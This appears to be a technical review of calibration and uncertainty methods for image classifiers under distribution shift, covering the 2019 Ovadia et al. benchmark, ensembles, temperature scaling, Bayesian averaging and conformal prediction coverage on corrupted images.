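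On ImageNet-v2, a set of newly collected photographs without artificial damage, recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The ECE improved from 8.5% to 6.5%, but the Brier score got worse. The method also worsened the performance of a network pretrained on 300 million images. The assumption that similarly degraded pictures arrive in a row is realistic for a car driving through fog, but much less so for a website that receives photos from thousands of different cameras.

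Test-time adaptation goes further and updates the network's parameters while it is in use. Since there are no labels, many methods reduce the entropy of the network's own predictions, which rewards higher confidence whether or not the answers are right. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, followed one such method on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and found that calibration error tripled during adaptation.

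Nam and colleagues also ran a fixed network through the 15 corruptions in sequence. Its ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but it fluctuated widely in between, and the pattern of errors across confidence levels differed considerably between the two sets. A single temperature cannot correct for these changes. Their alternative makes small random changes to the means and standard deviations of the network's early internal signals for an image. This mostly alters the image's style rather than its content. Confidence is then the share of altered versions that get the same answer as the original, reduced by a further factor in case adaptation has gone wrong. Compared with conventional calibration methods, this lowered the ECE by 13 percentage points on average across several adaptation methods and test sets, including CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

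## The 2019 Google benchmark of uncertainty methods under shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind measured uncertainty using the corruptions from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had built to measure accuracy. They also used handwritten digits, text, advertising data and bacterial genomes. As far as they knew, nobody had compared uncertainty methods under dataset shift on this scale. They asked how far one can trust each method's uncertainty on shifted data, whether a model that is calibrated on in-distribution data stays calibrated after a shift, and whether any method does consistently well as accuracy falls.

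Calibration got worse as shift increased for every method in the benchmark. The benchmark gave the first broad evidence that recalibrating a network on clean data does not keep it calibrated on strongly shifted data. Deep ensembles did best overall, though later studies have questioned the reasons for their advantage.

### Seven methods, tuned on clean data

The benchmark compares methods that only estimate the probability of each label given the input. It excludes models that also learn what typical inputs look like, and classifiers with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Some of these detectors need examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance, which makes a fair comparison difficult. The computing requirements below are for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

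| Method | Where the probabilities come from | Passes through the network per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | One trained network | 1 | 1 network |
| Temperature scaling | The same network, with its logits divided by one number | 1 | 1 network |
| Ensemble | Average of ten separately trained networks | 10 | 10 networks |
| Dropout | Average over random deletions of units | 128 | 1 network |
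| Variational inference | Average over randomly drawn weights | 128 | 2 numbers per weight |
| Last-layer dropout | Random deletions just before the last layer | 1, plus 127 repeats of the last layer | 1 network |
| Last-layer variational inference | Randomly drawn weights in the last layer only | 1, plus 127 repeats of the last layer | 1 network and a second copy of its last layer |

Variational inference is another approximation to Bayesian averaging. It replaces each weight of the network with a bell curve that has its own mean and standard deviation. Together these curves form a distribution $q(w)$ over all the weights, and training adjusts it to maximise

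$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the training data $D$. The second penalises $q(w)$ for differing from the prior $p(w)$, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. To classify an image, the method draws many sets of weights from $q(w)$ and averages their predictions. In the version used here, each weight has a separate distribution, so $q(w)$ cannot represent weight values that work well only in particular combinations.

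The team used an automated search to choose settings such as the learning rate and the dropout rate, minimizing negative log-likelihood (NLL) on data held out from the training set (10,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10). The search used no shifted data. Since the held-out images came from the training set, they did not include the originals of the corrupted test images. The team did not run this search for ImageNet, so the methods there may be further from their best settings.

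Variational inference required the most adjustment. To make it work on CIFAR-10, the team removed the network's batch-normalization layers, changed its activation function, carefully tuned its starting values, and applied the method to only one layer in each block. Its CIFAR-10 results therefore come from a different network from the one the other methods used. The team found it difficult to get variational inference working on ImageNet, and the ImageNet results include only the last-layer version.

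### Six data sets

| Data | Network | Shifted test data | Out-of-category test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet, a small image network | Rotation by 15° to 180°, or sideways movement by 2 to 14 pixels | notMNIST, images of letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at five severities | SVHN, photographed house numbers |
| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | The same 16 corruptions | None |
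| 20 Newsgroups, forum posts | LSTM, a network that reads words in order | None | Posts from ten other newsgroups, and sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark (LM1B) |
| Criteo, 37 million ad impressions | Network with three hidden layers | 5% to 95% of categorical values replaced at random | None |
| Bacterial genomes | Convolutional network | None | Sequences from 60 other classes of bacteria |

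The table lists posts from the ten odd-numbered newsgroups as out-of-category data, though the paper calls them "shifted". The team trained a network to assign posts only to the ten even-numbered newsgroups, so any label it gives these posts is wrong.

The ad task is to predict whether a user will click, using 13 numerical and 26 categorical features for each ad impression. To create a shift, the team replaced each categorical value with a random one at a fixed probability. This roughly imitates an advertising system in which categorical values appear and disappear over time.

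### Calibration error on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues computed each method's expected calibration error (ECE) on all 80 corrupted versions of each image test set and published the quartiles of the 80 values.

| ECE | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
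| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

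On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the plain network's ECE by about 60% at the median but by less than 40% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, it reduced ECE by less than a third at the median and by about a fifth at the upper quartile. The ensemble reduced ECE by more than 60% in all four cases. Its advantage over temperature scaling was clearest on the sets where calibration was worst. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, the ensemble's ECE was 0.053, compared with 0.129 for temperature scaling.

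The ensemble had the best Brier score and NLL at every quartile on both data sets, and the highest accuracy under shift, but it did not always have the lowest ECE. Dropout had a lower ECE at the lower quartile on both data sets and at the median on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling and variational inference also had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10. These differences are at most 0.01. The ensemble was the best method on the harder sets, but its ECE was still above 0.11 on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets.

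The paper's text doesn't match its tables for some of the other methods. The text describes dropout as consistently better than temperature scaling, which is true on CIFAR-10 but on ImageNet only for ECE. Dropout's median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, worse than temperature scaling's 0.726 and the plain network's 0.733, and its NLL was also worse than both. Dropout probably improved calibration but worsened resolution, perhaps because the team had not tuned the dropout rate for ImageNet. The text also describes last-layer dropout as worse than the plain network on shifted data, but on ImageNet it was better on all three measures at every quartile. For methods other than ensembles, I would trust the tables over the text.

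### Mistakes to avoid when reading the tables

The paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of categories, but the published values can't have been divided. The undivided score is at most 2, so the divided score could not exceed 0.002 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The published ImageNet medians are between 0.667 and 0.766. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have 10 categories each, so their limit would be 0.2, but the plain network's upper quartile on CIFAR-10 is 0.747, and the Brier axis of the MNIST plots in the conference version by Ovadia and colleagues reaches 1.6. The published scores are therefore undivided sums, which matters when comparing them with another paper's.

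The 25th and 75th percentile labels in the table's NLL rows for CIFAR-10 are almost certainly swapped. For the plain network, the table lists 2.356 as the 25th percentile, 1.120 as the median and 0.578 as the 75th percentile. A 25th percentile cannot be higher than a 75th, and the order is reversed for all seven methods. With the labels corrected, the upper quartile is 2.356 for the plain network, 1.685 for temperature scaling and 1.543 for the ensemble. The NLL rows for ImageNet and the ad data are in the right order.

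The team computed the quartiles separately for each method, so the median for dropout may come from a different corruption than the median for the ensemble. Subtracting one median from the other therefore does not give the typical difference between the two methods on the same images.

The team released its predictions, which allow exact comparisons. According to the documentation for Ovadia and colleagues' code, the release covers five independently trained models per method for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the ad data, but only one set of predictions per method for ImageNet. The ImageNet files therefore cannot show how much the results would vary with retraining. To save space, the team also rounded every probability below one in a million in these files to zero. If the true category of even one image has a probability of zero, the NLL recomputed from these files is infinite.

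The benchmark's code is no longer maintained. Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* describes its successor, Uncertainty Baselines, which merged this benchmark with others and covered 19 methods on nine data sets when it was announced.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that the 2019 work observed this failure without explaining its mechanism. The basic problem with temperature scaling is visible in how one fits the temperature.

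Google Research's *calibration_lib.py*, the benchmark's code for this step, searches for the temperature $T$ at which the slope of the NLL on labelled images is zero. Working out the derivative gives the condition

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{y_i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x_i)\,z_k(x_i), \qquad p = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

This is the equality that Mattei and Loureiro describe, written in terms of logits. The left side is the average logit of the true category, and the right side is what that average would be if the true categories occurred with the probabilities the network gives. On corrupted images, the left side falls because the true category has the highest logit less often. The right side falls only as much as the logits shrink or move closer together, and the fitting does not force the two sides to fall by the same amount.

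To see how large the problem can be, suppose a network chooses between two categories. On clean images, its two logits always differ by 4 and it is right 90% of the time. On corrupted images, they differ by 3 and it is right 60% of the time.

| Invented example | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between logits | 4 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence with no temperature | 98% | 95% |
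| Confidence with $T$ = 1.82, fitted on clean images | 90% | 84% |
| Confidence with $T$ = 7.4, fitted on corrupted images | 63% | 60% |

The temperature fitted to clean data reduces the overconfidence on corrupted images from 35 points to 24. This resembles the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results, where temperature scaling helped at every quartile but left a large error on the hardest sets. A temperature fitted to the corrupted images would make the network underconfident by 27 points on clean ones. No single temperature works for both, and the strength of the shift is usually unknown when a system is deployed.

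The failure therefore has more to do with the data used to fit the temperature than with temperature scaling itself. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) tested a method that takes corrupted versions of labelled images, picks the version on which the network's confidences are distributed most like those on the unlabelled test images, and fits the temperature on that version. This made temperature scaling reliable when the two confidence distributions were close. The method needs a collection of test images from the new conditions, so it can't correct the network's confidence on the first image after a shift.

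It also depends on confidence changing when accuracy does, and some shifts lower accuracy much more than confidence. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks on broad categories such as "dog" with some subtypes left out, then tested them on the missing subtypes. The test images were uncorrupted and the broad labels were still correct. On a 25-category version of ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

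They then corrupted pictures of the familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen by the same amount. Averaged over four data sets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points, while unfamiliar subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. Recalibration on familiar subtypes narrowed but did not close the calibration gap. The corruptions in the 2019 benchmark may therefore be a relatively easy test of whether confidence responds to a shift, because a network's logits do react to damage to the picture. Even so, on the ImageNet task, corruption lowered confidence by 18.6 points while accuracy fell by about 30.

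### Ad clicks: recalibration made the predictions worse

Team members Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado wrote in a January 2020 summary for a general audience that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". If they meant worse than no recalibration, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables contradict this, since temperature scaling beat the plain network on ECE, Brier score and NLL at every quartile. The ad data do support the statement.

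| Ad clicks | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.085 | 0.116 |

Temperature scaling was worse than the plain network on every measure at every quartile, possibly because the network was underconfident on clean data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, which would raise confidence on all inputs, including shifted ones where the network may already be overconfident.

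Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) show this happening in a later medical study, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* They trained two networks to detect two lung conditions on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system. All four temperatures they fitted on CheXpert images were between 0.75 and 0.82. Applying these temperatures to the MIMIC-CXR predictions hardly changed the ECE but raised mean confidence on wrong answers in all four cases, for instance from 72.1% to 76.4% for one network on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They fitted the temperatures on only 202 images, so the exact values are uncertain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also reports little change in ECE for satellite images under simulated cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403, after applying a temperature fitted on clean data.

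The ad data are also the clearest exception to the success of ensembles. The ensemble had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout overtook it once the team had randomised more than 60% of the categorical values. Dropout had clearly better ECE than the ensemble, which was slightly worse than the plain network at the median and upper quartile. The reliability component of the Brier score also measures calibration, but on that measure the ensemble was better than the other methods over most of the range. Its resolution, another component of the score, fell fastest.

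Variational inference failed on this task. Its Brier score was 0.512, its NLL 7.479 and its ECE 0.254 at all three quartiles, so randomising the features made no difference to its scores. These scores are consistent with a network that predicts "no click" with near certainty for every ad. If users click on 25.6% of the ads, such a network gets a Brier score of 0.512 when summed over both classes, and the paper reports that users clicked on about 25%.

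Always forecasting that share, a 25.6% chance of a click, would give a Brier score of about 0.381. At the median level of shift, the plain network (0.385) and temperature scaling (0.391) were slightly worse than this, while dropout (0.373) and the ensemble (0.366) were only slightly better. The predictions by then contained little useful information, so the choice of method mattered mostly for limiting the harm from misplaced confidence.

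### The reversed ranking on MNIST

Variational inference performed best on handwritten digits. It had the lowest accuracy on the clean test images, but by far the best Brier score under strong rotation or translation. The methods differed little in accuracy. For digits rotated by 60°, variational inference was the least confident method overall and the most accurate among predictions above a high confidence threshold. Under shift, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every method except the plain network.

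Reviewers of Ovadia et al. asked why variational inference did so well on MNIST and so poorly elsewhere, and the published paper does not settle the question. The small size of the MNIST network is a plausible reason. That network, LeNet, has only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and variational inference worked on it without the changes that CIFAR-10 required. Whatever the reason, how uncertainty methods rank on MNIST is weak evidence of how they rank on photographs.

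The MNIST shifts also have a problem with labels. A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, but its label is still 6. A network that confidently answers "9" gets the worst possible Brier score for an answer most people would give. When an image is moved sideways, pixels that leave one edge reappear at the other, so a movement of 14 pixels, half the image's width, can cut a digit in two. At these extremes, a method scores better simply by having low confidence. This can't fully explain the success of variational inference, which also did well at 60°, where most digits are still readable.

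### More parameters or more networks?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as a single network, and a reviewer asked whether this alone could explain its success. To find out, the team trained plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer). Under medium to strong shift, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the narrower ones.

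Doubling the filters gives most layers twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs, and so about four times as many weights. That is still far from ten times as many, so the control is incomplete, but it does show that making a single network larger was not enough to improve its calibration under shift, at least at this scale.

The team also varied the number of networks in an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, Brier scores kept improving up to 50 networks, but five gave most of the benefit, and ImageNet showed similar diminishing returns. The team therefore suggested that five networks, half the number used in the main experiments, may be enough. Dropout and variational inference also gained little from averaging more than about five predictions, so they didn't need the 128 passes used in the main experiments. The number of samples hardly mattered for the last-layer methods.

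### Inputs from no known category

Most methods trained on MNIST gave confident, low-entropy predictions for the letters in notMNIST, although variational inference was less confident. Some of these letters may resemble digits, but a calibrated system should not give confident predictions across the whole set.

Among CIFAR-10 networks tested on house numbers, those with temperature scaling had the highest entropy. This result is less impressive because a temperature above 1 also raises entropy on familiar images. The ensemble had both high entropy on house numbers and high accuracy on images from the categories it was trained on. Both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network.

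In the text experiment, most methods had the highest entropy on LM1B sentences, lower entropy on posts from the ten unfamiliar newsgroups, and the lowest on posts from the familiar ones. The unfamiliar newsgroups were the harder test because their posts resemble the training data in style. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on them, and temperature scaling did not raise uncertainty by much. The team also mixed familiar and unfamiliar texts and measured accuracy above each confidence threshold, counting every answer to an unfamiliar text as wrong. The ensemble did best by a clear margin. The last-layer methods, which add randomness only at the end of the network, gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network, particularly on LM1B.

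The genome experiment used a more realistic problem. The team trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, and the networks classified about 80% of new sequences from those classes correctly. The team then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test set. Ensembles again did best, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. But even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. Every sequence from an unknown class that passes this threshold counts as an error, so a test set with a larger share of such sequences would lower the percentage further.

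## Retests of ensembles, Bayesian averaging and prediction sets on corrupted images

Deep ensembles ranked first in the 2019 benchmark and have mostly stayed first in later tests, but the explanation for their success has changed. Averaging lowers confidence whether or not it was too high, which can account for part of the better calibration, and much of the remaining advantage comes with higher accuracy. Researchers have found that a more exact form of Bayesian averaging can be far less accurate on corrupted images than a single ordinary network. Prediction sets, which the 2019 benchmark did not test, lose their coverage guarantee on such images.

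### Comparing methods at their best temperature

The 2019 benchmark treated temperature scaling as one of seven methods and did not apply it to the other six. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that comparisons without temperature scaling can rank methods almost arbitrarily. A method may have a poor negative log-likelihood (NLL) only because its average confidence is too high or too low, which a single number, the temperature, can correct. They therefore compare methods at their best temperatures. They split the test set in half, fit each method's temperature on one half, compute its score on the other, and average the scores over five random splits.

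They applied this rule to nine ways of averaging predictions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using only clean images. Temperature scaling changed some rankings. On ImageNet, for example, giving each ensemble member a different random crop of the image raised accuracy but worsened the NLL. Once both versions had their best temperature, the ensemble with random crops beat the plain one. On the larger CIFAR networks, an ordinary single network mostly matched dropout and variational inference after temperature scaling.

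Ashukha and colleagues also measured how many separately trained networks a deep ensemble needs to match each method. Most of the popular methods averaged dozens of predictions but were only as good as an ensemble of a few networks. For a given number of passes per image, deep ensembles performed best. So deep ensembles still ranked first on clean images, as they had in 2019, but the differences among the methods that need less compute shrank.

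They also warn that a higher error-detection AUROC does not show that one model is better than another. Each model makes its own mistakes, so each AUROC measures how well a different set of errors is separated from correct predictions.

### Averaging lowers confidence

Let $p_k^{(m)}$ be the probability that member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ networks gives to category $k$. Then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

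The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the members' average confidence. They are equal only if some category is the top answer of every member. Averaging therefore cannot raise mean confidence, and it usually raises accuracy. Both effects reduce overconfidence but worsen underconfidence.

Suppose two networks sort 100 pictures into cats and dogs. On 80 pictures they give the same answer, each with 90% confidence. On the other 20 they disagree, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%. Each network is the more confident one on 10 of these, so each has a mean confidence of 87%. On a disputed picture, averaging their probabilities gives 65% to the more confident network's answer, so the ensemble's mean confidence is 85%.

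Suppose also that the more confident network is right on 16 of the 20 disputed pictures, and that each network accounts for 8 of those 16. Of the 80 shared answers, 77 are right in the clean set and only 69 in the corrupted set, but all the probabilities are the same in both sets.

| Invented example | One network, clean | Ensemble, clean | One network, corrupted | Ensemble, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
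| Mean confidence | 87% | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 93% | 79% | 85% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 | −8 points | +8 points | 0 |

In both sets, averaging lowers confidence by 2 points and raises accuracy by 6, which shifts the gap between them by 8 points. This corrects the overconfident networks but makes the calibrated ones underconfident.

A temperature that raises the ensemble's mean confidence on clean pictures from 85% to 93% also raises it to 93% on corrupted pictures, because the ensemble's probabilities are the same on both in this example. The ensemble is then overconfident by 8 points on corrupted pictures, as much as one network. It is still 6 points more accurate, but it is no longer better calibrated under corruption. Real networks usually disagree more on corrupted pictures, which this example leaves out, so a real ensemble may keep some of its calibration advantage.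 The 2019 tables don't show how much, because the benchmark had no temperature-scaled ensemble.

The order of the steps matters as well. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) compares calibrating each network before averaging with fitting one temperature after averaging. In the example, each network is already calibrated on clean pictures and the average is still underconfident, so calibrating the members first is not enough. To apply a temperature $T$ to the averaged probabilities $\bar p_k$, one computes

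$$\frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

Temperature scaling applied after averaging the members' predictions never changes the class an ensemble predicts. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that scaling the members' logits before averaging can change it.

The problem also occurs outside image classification. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) studied ensembles that forecast El Niño and found that they had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than almost all of their members. Temperature scaling corrected the ensembles' underconfidence and removed their disadvantage in NLL and Brier score on short-range forecasts.

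Some training methods make the underconfidence worse. Mixup, for instance, blends two pictures and trains the network on a label such as 70% cat and 30% dog. This makes each network less confident, and averaging lowers confidence further. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that combining ensembles with such softened labels improved accuracy but harmed calibration. They proposed a correction that improved both accuracy and calibration over either technique alone.

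*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports a better outcome from giving each ensemble member a different kind of augmentation and mixing in some unedited images. Calibration and accuracy improved on both clean and shifted data. The two results need not conflict, because this method builds on AugMix, which edits images without blending their labels.

### An ensemble or one larger network

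An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, and networks that are more accurate on clean images tend to be more accurate on shifted ones. Testing whether ensembles offer anything beyond accuracy therefore requires comparing them with single networks that are equally accurate on clean images. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) makes this comparison using existing collections of trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and concludes that a single larger network can match an ensemble's robustness and uncertainty estimates.

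The argument relies on plotting each model's performance on shifted data against its performance on clean data. Suppose single networks with 76% accuracy on clean images typically get 40% on shifted images, while those with 78% get 43%. If an ensemble of the 76% networks reaches 78% and 43%, it has gained accuracy but no extra robustness, since a single network with 78% clean accuracy would do as well. The 2022 study found that the ensembles' performance on shifted data could largely be predicted from their performance on clean data.

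The 2022 result is compatible with the 2019 control experiment, although the two seem to conflict. In the 2019 experiment, networks with twice as many filters were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium to strong shift, but doubling the width had not matched the ensemble's clean accuracy. This shows that extra parameters do not automatically help, while the 2022 result concerns larger networks that do become more accurate. An ensemble is still useful when no better single network is available, since training the same network several times is a simple way to gain accuracy.

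Ashukha and colleagues' results on clean images also suggest that ranking uncertainty methods by log-likelihood largely ranks them by accuracy. At the best temperature, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.95.

Instead of training separate networks, BatchEnsemble has all members share one weight matrix per layer. Each member has its own short lists of numbers that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, an extra member adds about 1,000 numbers instead of 262,000. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data.

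In one test, Blørstad and colleagues kept houses with extreme values of two features out of the training data. On these houses, the typical prediction error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both kinds of ensemble, and to about 0.54 for a single network and for dropout. The evidence for images is mixed. They cite one study in which BatchEnsemble was competitive with deep ensembles and another in which it was worse.

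### Exact Bayesian averaging fails on corrupted images

The 2019 benchmark included only rough approximations to Bayesian averaging. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested whether a closer approximation does better under shift. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through the space of possible weights and collects settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The method is so slow that even the small networks in this study took hours on eight graphics processors.

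In an earlier experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, a 20-layer ResNet with Bayesian averaging was over 5 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the same network trained ordinarily. But on images with the strongest pixelation, the averaged network got 44% right and the ordinary one 69%. The group then tested smaller networks. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 4, Bayesian averaging was less accurate than a single ordinary network on most corruptions, and did particularly badly on noise. On MNIST digits with fog or extra brightness, one version of Bayesian averaging was no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

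The cause is easiest to see in pixels that never vary. MNIST digits have black borders, so a corner pixel has the value 0 in every training image. Let $w$ be a first-layer weight attached to this pixel and $W'$ all the other weights. Because training always multiplies $w$ by zero, the fit to the training data $D$ does not depend on $w$. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, then

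$$p(w, W' \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid W')\,p(W')\,p(w)$$

The distribution of $w$ after training is therefore still its prior. Ordinary training is instead meant to find the single most probable value, which is $w = 0$ when the prior is bell-shaped and centered on zero. In practice, the usual penalty on large weights pushes $w$ toward zero.

A network sampled from the posterior has a random value for $w$. This does no harm while the pixel is black, but when a corruption brightens the pixel, the network multiplies the pixel's new value by $w$ and passes the result to the next layer.

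Suppose, for example, that a neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Its ordinary inputs add up to 2 when a certain pattern is present and to 0 when it is absent. It also has 100 border pixels that were always black, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 1. A corruption now raises all 100 pixels to 0.5 and leaves the ordinary inputs unchanged. In a sampled network, the border adds 0.5 times the sum of 100 random weights. This contribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$.

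| Output of the neuron | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image, either method | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted image, ordinary training | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted image, average over sampled networks | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The random contributions average to zero, but the neuron's outputs do not, because it replaces every negative sum with zero. Its average output without the pattern is now as high as it was for a clean image with the pattern. The random contributions would cancel in the average if the model were linear in its weights, and Izmailov and colleagues note that such models usually do not have the problem.

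Photographs seldom have pixels that are always black, but the argument covers any combination of inputs that stays constant in training. If two neighboring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value, their contribution to a neuron is

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2)$$

The last term is zero for every training image, so the data constrain only the sum of the two weights and leave their difference random. Noise makes the pixels unequal, which makes the random term nonzero. In convolutional networks, the same thing happens within the small patches that the first layer processes.

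Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, whereas ordinary training set the weights close to zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions worsened the averaged network's predictions but not the ordinary network's, while noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally.

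The explanation also fits how the results varied across corruptions. Noise breaks the regular relations between pixels, while rotating, scaling or moving a digit tends to preserve them, and the averaged networks were most competitive on those changes. The 2019 benchmark shifted MNIST only by rotation and sideways movement, so its good result for variational inference on digits is weak evidence of how the method performs under noise or fog.

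Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network whose unused weights are close to zero. Their robustness here comes from a difference between ensembles and Bayesian averaging, although Wilson and Izmailov see ensembles as a good approximation to it. This robustness depends partly on the penalty on large weights, because without it unused weights stay at their random starting values.

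The team's remedy is a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance along directions in which the training images hardly vary:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This improved accuracy on most corruptions and made Bayesian averaging competitive with deep ensembles, but the averaged network still did worse than a single ordinary one on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

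The experiments used small networks trained without data augmentation, which would have made some constant combinations of pixels vary. The results show that a closer approximation to the posterior is not necessarily safer under shift. They do not show that Bayesian averaging gives badly calibrated probabilities on corrupted images, because the experiments measured accuracy, and a network that gets 44% right can still be calibrated if its confidence falls to 44%.

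### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of categories instead of a single answer and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It works with any trained classifier. A common version scores each category $y$ by $1 - p_y(x)$, so improbable categories have high scores. One computes the score of the true category for $n$ labelled calibration images, chooses a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, and sets a threshold:

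$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest calibration score}, \qquad C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat q \,\}$$

With nine calibration images and $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. The set for a new image misses the true category only if that category's score is higher than all nine. If the ten images come from the same source in random order, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the set misses the true category at most one time in ten.

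The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and test images is equally likely. Corruption breaks this condition because it tends to lower the predicted probability of the true category, which makes a corrupted image more likely than a clean one to have the highest score. Even without a shift, the 90% guarantee is an average over images, so coverage can be lower for some categories.

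*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) reports coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true category, on ImageNet-C with a target of 90%. Average coverage was 78.7% at severity 1, 58.7% at severity 3 and 29.8% at severity 5. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports coverage for each corruption, also with a 90% target and a threshold set on clean images. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, coverage was 56% at severity 3 and 28% at severity 5, close to the earlier figures.

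| Corruption | Coverage, severity 3 | Coverage, severity 5 | Empty sets, severity 5 | Non-empty sets without the true category, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84.1% | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 52.2% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Pixelation | 68.5% | 37.1% | 25.8% | 37.1% |
| Zoom blur | 52.8% | 36.7% | 27.2% | 36.1% |
| Fog | 62.9% | 36.0% | 26.4% | 37.6% |
| Frost | 44.1% | 33.1% | 30.5% | 36.4% |
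| Elastic stretching | 70.6% | 26.4% | 16.4% | 57.2% |
| Snow | 49.4% | 26.2% | 34.9% | 38.9% |
| Defocus blur | 50.0% | 22.9% | 49.7% | 27.4% |
| Motion blur | 51.2% | 22.0% | 42.5% | 35.5% |
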